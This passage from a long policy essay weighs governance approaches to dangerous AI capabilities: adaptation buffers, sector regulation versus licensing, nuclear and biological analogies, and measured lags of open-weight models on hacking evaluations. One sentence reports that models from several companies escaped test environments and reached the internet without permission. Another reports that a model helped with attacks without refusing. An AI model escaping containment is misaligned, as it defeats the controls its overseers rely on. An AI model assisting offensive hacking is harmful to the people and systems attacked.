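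Secrecy can shorten the buffer too. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that society's defences depend on the time between a developer telling governments about a dangerous capability and malicious actors getting it. If Alder's developer keeps its test results private for the first six of the 18 months, the water companies have only a year. Toner's approach therefore gives governments a strong reason to require the kind of reporting that Winter and Bullock propose.

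The argument also leaves out loss of control. People have long experience of adapting to the misuse of new tools, but they have never lived with machines more capable than themselves. Toner is much less confident that adaptation would work in that case.

### A plan mainly for defences

Toner's approach needs a standing plan just as much as a regime of denial would. A government has to start replacing old software in thousands of utilities before an attack happens. In the 80,000 Hours interview she quoted the saying that plans are useless "but planning is everything", by which she meant that governments should have many measures ready and enough information to tell which ones they need.

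Such a plan is harder to carry out than a ban. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the executive branch can act alone to restrict a company, but resilience requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, agencies to work together, and someone to pass warnings to local organisations. They think the federal government does this badly, which makes restrictions more tempting. The events of June fit their description. The export controls on Anthropic took effect immediately, while the executive order included a promise of help for rural hospitals and local utilities but no new money.

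A government may also neglect defences because it is busy with controls. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warned that trying to keep advanced models from bad actors could divert money and political effort from upgrading cyber infrastructure.

A plan based on Toner's argument could use warning signs agreed in advance, as Rosen and Covino propose. For each defence, it could name the agency responsible and the money that agency could spend immediately. It could also include a delay with an end date. In Alder's case, the developer might hold back the weights for six months while engineers repaired the largest water systems. To extend the delay by six months, officials would have to say which repairs they expected to finish in that time, which would make it harder for a temporary delay to turn into permanent denial.

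Some controls would remain in place throughout. *Beyond the Binary* argues that preparation should reinforce the governance of advanced AI and never replace it, and Toner's support for limited delays is compatible with that. But a plan like this would be hard to apply to a capability with no known workable defence, because officials would have no repairs to wait for and so no obvious date to end the delay.

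## The case against a standing framework

The plans described so far all ask officials to settle something in advance, whether a threshold, a legal power or the end date of a delay. Their opponents think a government knows too little about AI to settle much of this, and may do harm by trying. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both study military technology, would leave AI to existing regulators, one sector at a time. David Sacks, the investor Marc Andreessen and, in its stated policy, the Trump administration would wait until someone shows that a particular danger is real. Sacks also disagrees with Horowitz and Kahn about the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines. He uses it as a warning of what AI regulation could become, while they list it among their models for regulation.

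### Regulating AI where people use it

Horowitz and Kahn regard AI as a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a bomb. In their AI Frontiers commentary, they point out that institutions already govern almost every activity in which someone might use AI, from consumer products and bank loans to weapons testing. They want these institutions to write standards and best practices specific to AI. Besides the FDA, they cite as models the international bodies for civil aviation and telecommunications and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, all of which manage the safe use of things that many states and people already have.

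Suppose a hospital uses Alder, the imaginary model from earlier, to read scans, and a bank uses it to assess loans. A medical regulator would test how often Alder misses a tumour, and a banking supervisor would check whether it refuses loans unfairly. Each knows its own field and the harm a mistake can do there. A new AI agency would have to learn both fields, and Alder's score on a general test of danger would be of little use to either regulator.

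Horowitz and Kahn also doubt that AI deserves special treatment as a weapons risk. They think it is still uncertain whether models give unskilled people dangerous knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. AI is also only one of several things that could help a country build such weapons. Horowitz and Kahn note that more physics PhDs would help too, and nobody regulates advanced degrees like weapons. But a degree takes years and trains one person, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can copy them in an afternoon.

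The sector-by-sector approach has the most trouble with the ability that alarmed officials in 2026, Alder's skill at attacking water plants. That skill falls under no sector's regulator until somebody uses it, and a criminal would use it without seeking approval. A water regulator could order plants to repair their software, but it could not make Alder's developer wait a month while they did so.

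Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, object more generally to relying on laws written for other purposes and industries. They borrow the idea of debt from programmers, who use it for shortcuts that make later changes harder. One of their examples is American privacy law. Congress never passed a comprehensive privacy law, only narrow acts that each responded to one sector or scandal. It passed a 1988 law on video rentals, for example, after a reporter found out what a Supreme Court nominee had been watching. They see the June export controls as another such shortcut, and they want a new expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, competition and data.

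Horowitz and Kahn could answer that they asked for institutions to be upgraded, not neglected. Congress could give the water regulator more staff and a duty to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. That would greatly improve defence, but someone else would still have to deal with the AI developer.

### Waiting until a danger is real

On his podcast in May 2025, Sacks called loss of control and widespread job losses legitimate worries, but said that people were hyping them to a level for which there was "simply no evidence", according to the partisan site Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Andreessen argued in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, that existing laws forbid most of the crimes people might commit with AI, and that governments should use AI to strengthen their defences.

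The administration's stated policy is similar. The June executive order, as printed in the Federal Register, opens by saying the administration will not stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation" and will work closely with industry as AI's capabilities evolve. A month later, the outgoing White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said there would be no formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

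Holding back on rules still leaves room for defensive work. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*, Sacks said he wanted companies and agencies to scan their code for hidden flaws and patch them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a conference of the Milken Institute (2026) that the question about Mythos was how to use it to harden government systems. For software, at least, this is close to what Toner recommends.

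The dispute over when to act is an example of a dilemma that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can easily change its course but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, businesses and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission that studied the motor car in its early years and thought its worst problem was the dust from untarred roads. The commission could do something about the dust, but it couldn't foresee what cars would do to cities. By the time anybody knew, people had built their lives around driving.

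Supporters of restraint stress how little people know early on, while supporters of a framework stress how hard it is to change course later. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. That advice counts against a permanent licensing agency, which is hard to abolish once it has staff, a budget and companies that profit from its rules. It also counts against publishing the weights of a model whose abilities nobody has tested. Waiting for evidence is less risky with a model that stays on its developer's servers.

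### Thresholds, queues and large firms

A threshold has to be based on something officials can measure, and what they can measure early may have little to do with danger. California's 2024 bill, for example, would have covered models based on their training cost. Dean Ball wants a threshold based on tested hacking ability, which avoids that mistake, but he still expects problems because the list of risks will grow fast, safeguards will become more varied, and someone will have to measure and grade all of this quickly.

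Sacks preferred to leave the line vague. On the day Trump signed the order, he wrote that officials meant it only for models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not for small updates like the move from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 (NewsBusters, *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, 2026). This would spare companies some pointless reviews. But a step change is still a threshold, even without a number, and a developer could reach Mythos's level through five updates that each looked too minor to count. A published test that an agency can revise, as Winter and Bullock suggest, seems a better answer to the problem of early thresholds than no test.

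Sacks's best-known objection is that a federal regulator would cause delays. In August 2026, he said it would become a "DMV for AI", after the American state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their waits. He was criticising a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Sacks said the AI version would in practice be a government agency that tested and approved models before release. He argued that companies would wait in line while China, which would not adopt the same constraints, moved ahead.

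A delay hurts small companies most. Google can afford to wait three months for approval, but a start-up with one product and six months of cash may not survive the wait. Since 2025, Sacks has accused Anthropic of wanting this result, and Andreessen's essay compares executives who ask for regulation to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition. Dario Amodei replied that equating regulation with capture was too simple. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026) reports that Sacks then argued that regulation often arises because rich industries persuade governments to write the rules they want.

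Amodei also said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that burden the leading developers and spare smaller ones, for instance by exempting companies below a certain revenue or training budget. Fortune's AI editor, Jeremy Kahn (2026), mostly sides with Amodei in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* He notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, but admits that big chains probably find the rules easier to follow. The comparison is limited because a restaurant doesn't need an inspector's approval for each new dish. Exemptions are a better reply to the charge of capture, but an exemption based on training cost has the same problem as the Californian bill, since a cheap model can be dangerous too.

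How much a review slows companies depends largely on its length. Sacks called the executive order's cut from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. He evidently found a short, voluntary review acceptable.

Slow approval could also leave defenders without good tools. Ball thinks models like Mythos will make software safer overall only if many defenders, large and small, can use them. In spring 2026, he writes, Anthropic apparently asked the White House to let it give Mythos to somewhat more operators of critical infrastructure, and the White House refused. Officials followed no formal process and cited no particular law. Ball is probably right that some operators lost useful time, but the government had no licensing regime, so the refusal did not result from one.

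### Who would hold the power

American practice gives some support to Ball's fear that a regulator with a veto would hoard the best hacking models. Through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, an interagency group decides which software flaws the government will disclose and which it will keep secret. If Microsoft can use Mythos, it may find and repair flaws that American spies were relying on. Ball would happily accept that loss, but a regulator that answered to the intelligence agencies might use its veto to prevent it.

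Sacks worries more about speech. In August he summed up his disagreement with Amodei by calling frontier AI "too powerful to centralize". Four days after the November midterms, he predicted that Democrats would create a federal AI department, require its approval for frontier models and use it to suppress what officials considered misinformation. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports the prediction along with several actual proposals, which concern testing, liability and shutdowns rather than censorship.

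Some of those proposals would still create strong powers. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency that could inspect laboratories, block releases and order shutdowns. A bipartisan House bill would let the homeland security secretary suspend AI products. Before the election, the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a power to block unsafe models. Companies could challenge those blocks in federal court.

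A right of appeal would address part of Sacks's worry. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider "presidential regulation" of the kind Anthropic faced in June less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rules. A new law could require officials to publish their reasons and defend them in court. But it would also make an improvised measure routine, so an administration that wanted to abuse the measure could do so more often.

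### What companies tell officials, and what cases teach them

The executive order assumes that companies will voluntarily share dangerous findings if officials ask. It promises them confidentiality and protection for their intellectual property, and allows officials to share their own assessments in return. A company might well tell more to an agency that can't punish it than to one that can. If the law required it to report, it might disclose only what its lawyers thought it had to.

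There is some evidence that this works. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that by May 2026 CAISI had at least nominally carried out 40 evaluations of models before their release, although it had no power to require them. CAISI also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, then deleted the details from its website within days.

But the June controls fell on a company that had already let the government test its model. That gave other companies the reason to keep quiet that Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe. To keep companies talking, a government would have to promise in advance how it would use what it learned, and that promise would be a small part of a standing framework. Under a voluntary system, the government also learns nothing from a developer that doesn't take part.

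Officials also learn from experience, and they may learn more from one model that can actually break into computers than from years of forecasts. Product liability law develops this way, as courts decide who must pay for harm that has already happened. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval regime, and notes that Europe's strict liability rules start on 9 December.

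The government did learn from Mythos. The clearinghouse for software flaws fits what the model can do, and officials would probably have struggled to design it in 2023. Yet Ball, who shares much of Sacks's distrust of regulators, thinks liability often handles rare catastrophes badly. A company that helped cause a pandemic could never pay for the harm, and once damages are large enough to bankrupt it, the threat of more adds no deterrence. Learning to patch software also would not prepare anyone to stop a pathogen.

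### How the position moved in 2026

In January, Sacks warned that pessimism could make America "lose the AI race" (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). He later conceded that the cyber risks from Mythos were real. By early May, on Ball's reading, he accepted that companies would have to stagger the release of such models in some way, presumably with the government involved, rather than offer them to the public as soon as they were ready.

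Kevin Hassett went further and called for drug-style approval. On 6 May he said the White House was studying an executive order to treat new models "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, reportedly toned this down within the administration. Sacks told Fox Business that an FDA for AI would solve a problem he didn't think the country had. He worried more that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months.

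Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May, but called off the signing that day after Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had each spoken to him. Trump said the order "could have been a blocker". Görgen points out that reviews were voluntary under the leaked draft, which already ruled out mandatory licensing. But Sacks had told a senior official he feared that voluntary reviews would one day become compulsory. The order Trump signed twelve days later still said it could not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, so Hassett's idea was not adopted.

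Licensing came back in another form ten days later with the export controls on Anthropic. The order's ban on licensing did not cover them because they rested on a different law. Sacks, who had spent weeks opposing an approval regime, defended the decision the next day. By September he was saying that safety was up to developers and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

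Ball had anticipated this in early May, when he described federal policy as "Just 'cause we said so" and warned that people who disliked regulation might be so unprepared for AI's risks that they would stumble into something worse than Biden's approach. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described the same shift that month, reporting that companies were again submitting models for government review before releasing them widely.

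A supporter of restraint could reply that officials lost their nerve in June and should have waited for better evidence. That may be true, but few governments would wait when senior officials believed they faced a national security threat and nobody could quickly tell them how serious it was. Restraint therefore depends on the kind of expert staff that Leicht and Phillips-Robins want the government to hire.

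## How the spread of AI differs from the spread of weapons

Waiting for proof that a model is dangerous is a reasonable policy if the capability spreads slowly, or if officials can take it back later. Nuclear weapons have spread slowly. Eighty-one years after the first explosion, nine states have them and, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group does. Many proposals for AI assume that governments could get a similar result by controlling chips and model weights.

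The table compares nuclear weapons with AI models. Its last column lists features of biological and cyber weapons that resemble AI more closely.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI models | A closer comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips, which better methods can partly replace | Biological: ordinary laboratory supplies |
| Cost over time | Stays high | Falls quickly for a fixed capability | Biological: DNA synthesis has become much cheaper |
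| Copying | Every bomb needs new material | Anyone with the weights can copy them | Cyber: a thief can copy an attack program |
| Detection | Tests and enrichment leave physical traces | Data centres are visible, but a model's abilities are not | Biological: weapons work looks like medical research |
| Owner | Governments | Mostly private companies | Biological: universities and companies hold many pathogens |
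| Civilian use | Electricity, medicine and research | Almost every industry | Cyber: defenders use the same tools as attackers |
| Reversal | A state can dismantle its weapons | Nobody can recall downloaded weights | Biological: nobody can recall a published gene sequence |

### Making, copying and finding them

A country that wants a nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and needs more for every further bomb. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI. In their AI Frontiers commentary, Horowitz and Kahn accept that a few companies dominate the supply. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the best chips using machines from the Dutch company ASML, and Nvidia leads in design. But Horowitz and Kahn expect this dominance to be temporary, because Chinese companies have strong financial reasons to catch up. A developer with too few chips can also look for more efficient algorithms, while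 someone building a bomb has far less room to use less uranium.

Training a model doesn't use up the chips, either. The developer of Alder, the imaginary model that can attack water plants, could start training another model on the same machines the next day. Hatz notes that Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling computing power, see limits in the comparison with uranium. Chips would be harder for inspectors to detect because they are not radioactive, and the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

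Because AI is easy to copy, moral pressure is also less effective at controlling its spread. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, credits stigma with helping to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, but points out that the weapons are also hard to build. Many AI systems are easy to reproduce once somebody has developed them, so he doubts that stigma would be enough and suggests reinforcing it with licences and chip tracking.

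The spread of nuclear weapons was easier to detect than the spread of AI. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* adds that some senior American officials still refused to believe that their monopoly was over. It predicts that there will be no equivalent of those filters to detect the arrival of superintelligence.

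Smaller advances are hard to see too. A satellite can photograph a data centre, and sales records can show how many chips went into it, but someone has to test the model inside to learn whether it can attack a water plant. Hatz cites a more hopeful study by Baker of how countries verified nuclear arms agreements. Baker concluded that the verification problems for AI might be manageable if inspectors concentrated on hardware and governments developed the methods in advance. That would help to verify a limit on very large training projects, but would do less to find a small group running a downloaded model.

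A country can also undo its nuclear programme, as South Africa did when it dismantled the six warheads it had built. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in July 2026, calls the risk of misuse from releasing a dangerous open-weight model irreversible.

### Owners, customers and thresholds

Governments built the world's nuclear weapons and keep them under tight control, but private companies develop most advanced AI. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares the heads of those companies with the American president, who can order a nuclear launch on his own authority. Sam Altman or Dario Amodei can decide to release a model that may harm millions of people, though unlike the harm from a missile strike, this harm would come later, through what other people did with the model.

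Gibbons finds the analogy helpful as a warning against placing so much responsibility on one person. It also shows a difficulty in drafting an AI treaty. The nuclear nonproliferation treaty binds governments, which own the weapons, while an AI treaty would have to bind governments to control companies that may have more expertise than their regulators.

Restricting a technology does more harm when it has many civilian uses. Horowitz and Kahn note that nuclear power provides less than 10% of the world's energy, whereas businesses could use AI almost anywhere. A country without nuclear power can burn gas or build wind farms, but a company that loses access to the best AI models may have no good substitute. Most of the companies affected will have had no interest in hacking.

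Horowitz and Kahn also object that AI becomes more useful by degrees, whereas even a crude nuclear weapon changes a state's position in the world. Possession of nuclear weapons is therefore close to a yes-or-no question. A rule for AI has to set a capability threshold, and models just above and just below it may be almost equally dangerous. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence could change this by giving its first owner a lasting advantage, but they call the concept ambiguous and unproven.

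The nuclear disputes that Röhrlich describes suggest that the lack of an obvious threshold for AI is a normal starting point and no reason to give up on nonproliferation. Nuclear technology didn't come with an obvious threshold either, and governments had to negotiate one. Several people involved in the early nuclear age believed they could not stop the weapons from spreading at all.

Her reply answers the objection about thresholds, but not the problem of how long international agreements take. She says it took more than a decade after the Second World War to create the first international nuclear authority, and McNamara says the nonproliferation treaty took about 25 years. During those negotiations, the cost of a bomb and the scarcity of its materials kept the number of nuclear states low. Negotiators on AI would not have this advantage, because AI would keep getting cheaper and easier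 to copy during the talks.

### Germs and stolen hacking tools

Biological weapons resemble AI in several ways that nuclear weapons don't. A pathogen copies itself, the equipment for growing it is common in hospitals and universities, and knowledge matters more than any single material. In 2018 Canadian scientists published how they had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. Other laboratories can read their method, just as AI developers can read a paper on how to train a model.

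The record of biological arms control is discouraging. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the weapons but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory can look much alike from outside, as can a data centre training a medical model and one training a hacking model.

A pathogen is a physical thing that someone has to grow, keep alive and transport, and a mistake at any of these stages can ruin an attempt to use it as a weapon. This is why a control at one step, such as screening DNA orders, can work without controls on all biological knowledge. A model's weights go through no comparable stage at which a copy might be lost.

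The best precedent for how quickly AI capabilities can be copied is a cyber weapon. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an attack program that the US National Security Agency, one of the world's best-funded intelligence agencies, had developed for its own use. Within four weeks, criminals, or a state acting like them, had built it into WannaCry, a program that spread by itself around the world, locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry disrupted hospitals across Britain. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea for the attack.

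EternalBlue exploited one flaw in Microsoft Windows, and anyone who installed Microsoft's patch was safe from it. A model like Alder would be harder to neutralise because it can look for new flaws after engineers have patched the old ones. But defenders could use a similar model to find those flaws first, which nobody can do with a single stolen attack program.

### What the nuclear comparison is good for

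The nuclear literature still has some use despite these differences. The 43 works in Hatz's review fall into four groups, covering the first attempts to govern nuclear technology, rivalry between great powers, international institutions, and the safety regulation of domestic industry. The last group is the most optimistic, because rules for nuclear power stations, like those for aircraft, give regulators tested ways to demand evidence of safety and to learn from accidents.

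Hatz argues that critics of the nuclear analogy often miss what writers use it for. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence, which can be useful for showing how AI differs from nuclear weapons. Others look for mistakes to avoid. Ord, for example, studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that even wartime secrecy would not keep AI rivals from staying close behind, so he warned developers not to put off safety research until the last moment in the hope that secrecy would protect their lead. A third group uses the history to make ambitious ideas respectable, arguing that if serious politicians in the 1940s could discuss handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body, people today can discuss something similar for AI.

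This defence works best for the cautionary lessons. Ord's conclusion assumes only that rivals spy on each other and that ideas leak. A proposal for an AI agency with nuclear-style inspectors depends on a much closer similarity between AI and nuclear weapons, and Hatz finds that most analyses of that idea stress its limits. She also cites a warning from Zaidi and Dafoe that nuclear history happened only once, so nobody can tell which parts of it were luck.

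*The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, a Foreign Affairs article that Minval published in Russian, accepts that the nuclear regime looks like a success. In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within a decade. But the article gives much of the credit to luck and only part of it to international institutions. South Korea and Taiwan stopped their programmes under American pressure, backed by promises of protection. Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. Sweden and Switzerland decided that a bomb would cost too much. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined enough to build nuclear weapons, and did.

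Hardly any of those restraints would work against the misuse of AI. The United States could threaten to leave South Korea undefended, but it has no such leverage over a criminal gang. Expense deterred Sweden and Switzerland, but it will deter fewer people each year if the cost of a given AI capability keeps falling. Air strikes on a data centre would not remove copies of a model that people had already downloaded. The restraints are more relevant to governments that want to build their own frontier models, because those need large sites and foreign chips.

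The article also notes that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. Models from several companies have escaped test environments and reached the internet without permission, but the escapes caused no widespread damage and had little to do with most people's lives. Röhrlich, however, thinks it is too simple to say that Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

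Relying too heavily on the weapons analogy is dangerous. Gibbons points to officials, including Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who describe AI as a new Manhattan Project, and thinks this framing misdirects policy when the government needs time to deal with the technology's threats. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. In nonproliferation, that would mean treating any leak as total failure, even though a control that delays most attackers for a few months may be worth having.

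LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks. That is sensible, given how long nuclear treaties took. But a government that governs AI only at home is still exposed to models that other countries release, and its exposure grows the faster those models catch up.

### How far behind the open models are

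Several groups have tried to measure the lag between a closed model's release and that of an open-weight model that performs about as well. This lag is a rough estimate of the length of Toner's adaptation buffer.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score, and found an average gap of 8 points. An earlier Epoch AI estimate had put the lag at three months and the gap at about 7 points, so on this index the open models had not been catching up.

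The conversion from points to months is only approximate. Epoch says 8 points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but the two came out eight and a half months apart. Progress comes in jumps, so a lag depends on when the last jump happened. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch gives Kimi K2.6, the strongest open model in its table that spring, 151.6 points, with a plausible range of 148 to 159. It gives GPT-5.5 158.2 points, with a range of 155 to 166.

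A general index can also hide large differences between skills. On a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open models were about seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. For an official trying to predict when criminals will be able to attack water plants, an average that includes mathematics and general knowledge is a poor substitute for a measure of hacking ability.

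AISI measured hacking directly by giving models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a website or breaking a code. The easiest tasks suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest normally called for ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model from five months earlier.

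AISI also ran longer trials in which a model had to attack a simulated company network without help. The best-known trial has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released nearly seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 matched the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry through a long plan.

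AISI estimated the lag from these results at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. The fall matters because it concerns a dangerous skill and because one organisation measured it using similar methods each time. However, the networks were easier targets than many real ones, because nobody was defending them and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also made little effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

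Other estimates are similar. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates a gap of four to eight months, based on outside data, and reports that it has narrowed over two years. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a programmer's tracker (yaroslavvb, 2026), measures the lag by finding the first closed model to reach each open model's score. On that measure, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June, but it scored 51 on an index where the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The lag in months can be short even when the gap in ability is large if the closed companies have just made a big advance.

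*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the discussion site LessWrong, suggests that the usual figures for the lag are too low. It found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests, whose questions developers are less likely to have trained on. A four-month lag would then be nearly eight months. The analysis also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often access open models through outside hosting companies, some of which may run them badly.

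These figures don't show what happens after a sudden jump in capability. AISI says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, showed some of the largest advances in hacking it had seen, and that it can't predict from its results whether open models will repeat them. If the same lag applied, equivalent open models would have arrived between August and November.

The next strong open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, appeared in July. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in joint tests by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, it beat GLM-5.2 at offensive hacking but remained far behind the leading American models. It helped with attacks without refusing, but could not complete the hardest stages of turning a flaw in Google's Chrome browser into a working attack. Its weaker hacking ability qualifies the alarm in Washington, where people judged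 Kimi K3 mostly by its general ability. Mythos Preview was only about three months old when Kimi K3 appeared, so the result is consistent with a lag of four months or of much longer.

### What it costs to match an older model

Cost determines how many people can use a capability once it exists. AISI compared the costs of two pairs of models on tasks that both models in a pair had solved every time. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, or about 45 times less.

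These are advertised prices for using the models, so they reflect each company's profit margin as well as its efficiency. The comparison also leaves out tasks on which either model was unreliable. V4-Pro did much worse in the simulated networks than on the short tasks, so an attacker who wanted to take over a whole company would not necessarily save as much money by using it.

The cost of training matters more for Toner's argument, since it limits who can produce a model independently. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 21 trillion trillion arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and scores 126 on the index. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scores 141 and took an estimated 4.9 trillion trillion operations. The computing needed to reach GPT-4's level therefore fell by more than a factor of four in under two and a half years, and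 probably by much more, because the later model was much better.

The computing needed to reach a given score sometimes appears to fall faster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and the version of DeepSeek-R1 released that May both score about 142, but Epoch estimates that DeepSeek's model took about an eighth as much computing. This doesn't establish an eightfold fall in three months, because the two companies may differ in efficiency, outsiders can only estimate what each used, and a later developer may have learned from an earlier one's published methods or even its model's answers.

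The estimates support Toner's claim about the direction of costs, but they don't establish how much the cost of dangerous capabilities changes each year. They also leave out salaries, failed experiments and data, which a new developer would have to pay for.

### Counting the days

These lags are long enough for some defences and too short for others. AISI's range of 4 to 7 months is about 120 to 210 days. Suppose the government starts work only when a closed model comes out. It tests the model for 30 days, the longest review the June executive order allows. It then takes 14 days to decide what to do, as long as the Commerce Department took in June to let the first group of customers back onto Mythos 5. Subtracting those 44 days leaves roughly 76 to 166 days for defences.

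Three real cases suggest how much a government can do in that time.

- **Software repairs.** In 2021 CISA, in its Binding Operational Directive 22-01, gave civilian federal agencies two weeks to fix newly discovered flaws that attackers were already exploiting.
- **DNA screening.** The White House science office published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 29 April 2024. Its rules for buyers with federal research money were due to start on 26 April 2025, 362 days later.
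- **A vaccine.** Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Britain's medicines regulator authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, 326 days later.

| Defence | Days needed | With a 4-month lag (76 days left) | With a 7-month lag (166 days left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a known software flaw | 14 | 62 to spare | 152 to spare |
| Bring in DNA screening rules | 362 | 286 short | 196 short |
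| Develop and authorise a vaccine | 326 | 250 short | 160 short |

The last two columns are calculated by subtraction, and the software row is the most optimistic. Its two-week figure is a deadline for an agency that has engineers and knows which flaw to fix. Microsoft released a patch that would have stopped WannaCry, but many British hospitals still hadn't installed it when the attack came 59 days later. A model like Alder might also find hundreds of flaws at once, and someone would have to write a patch for each before anyone could install it. The time is probably enough for well-staffed companies, but a small water utility could easily go 76 days before anyone looked at the problem.

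The biological rows need more caution, because AISI measured only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. Nobody has published a comparable lag for help with pathogens. An attacker would also need laboratory time after getting the model, which could add months. The vaccine was also exceptionally fast, drawing on years of earlier research and enormous public spending. Even so, most of the world's population did not get a dose until well after December 2020. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccines, wants to cut the time to 100 days, which would fit within the longer lag but not the shorter one.

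A government that tested models before release, against a threshold it had already chosen, would regain the 44 days. Those six weeks could be very valuable to hospitals installing repairs but would hardly matter for the vaccine, which would still be 116 to 206 days late. To have a vaccine ready in time, scientists would have to start four to seven months before the closed model came out, and they would need to know which pathogen to work on. They couldn't learn that from a model's test results, so they could work only on known threats or on treatments that protect against many pathogens, and officials would have to fund this work based on a forecast.

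DNA screening is different because the slow part is writing the rules and getting companies to follow them. Nine days after the American rules were due to start, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them, so a year had not been enough to settle them. Once suppliers screen their orders, they only need to update a list when they are warned about a newly dangerous sequence.

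## Whether controls on chips, model weights and access hold

A lag of 4 to 7 months between closed and open models is too short to prepare most defences. Governments can try to lengthen it by controlling who buys advanced chips, how well companies guard their model weights, who uses hosted models and which weights developers publish. If people can get around these controls, a framework that relies on them will fail, no matter how early officials wrote it.

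### The AI Diffusion Rule

The most ambitious plan for such controls came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the US Commerce Department's export controls on civilian technology. BIS issued it in January 2025, days before Joe Biden left office.

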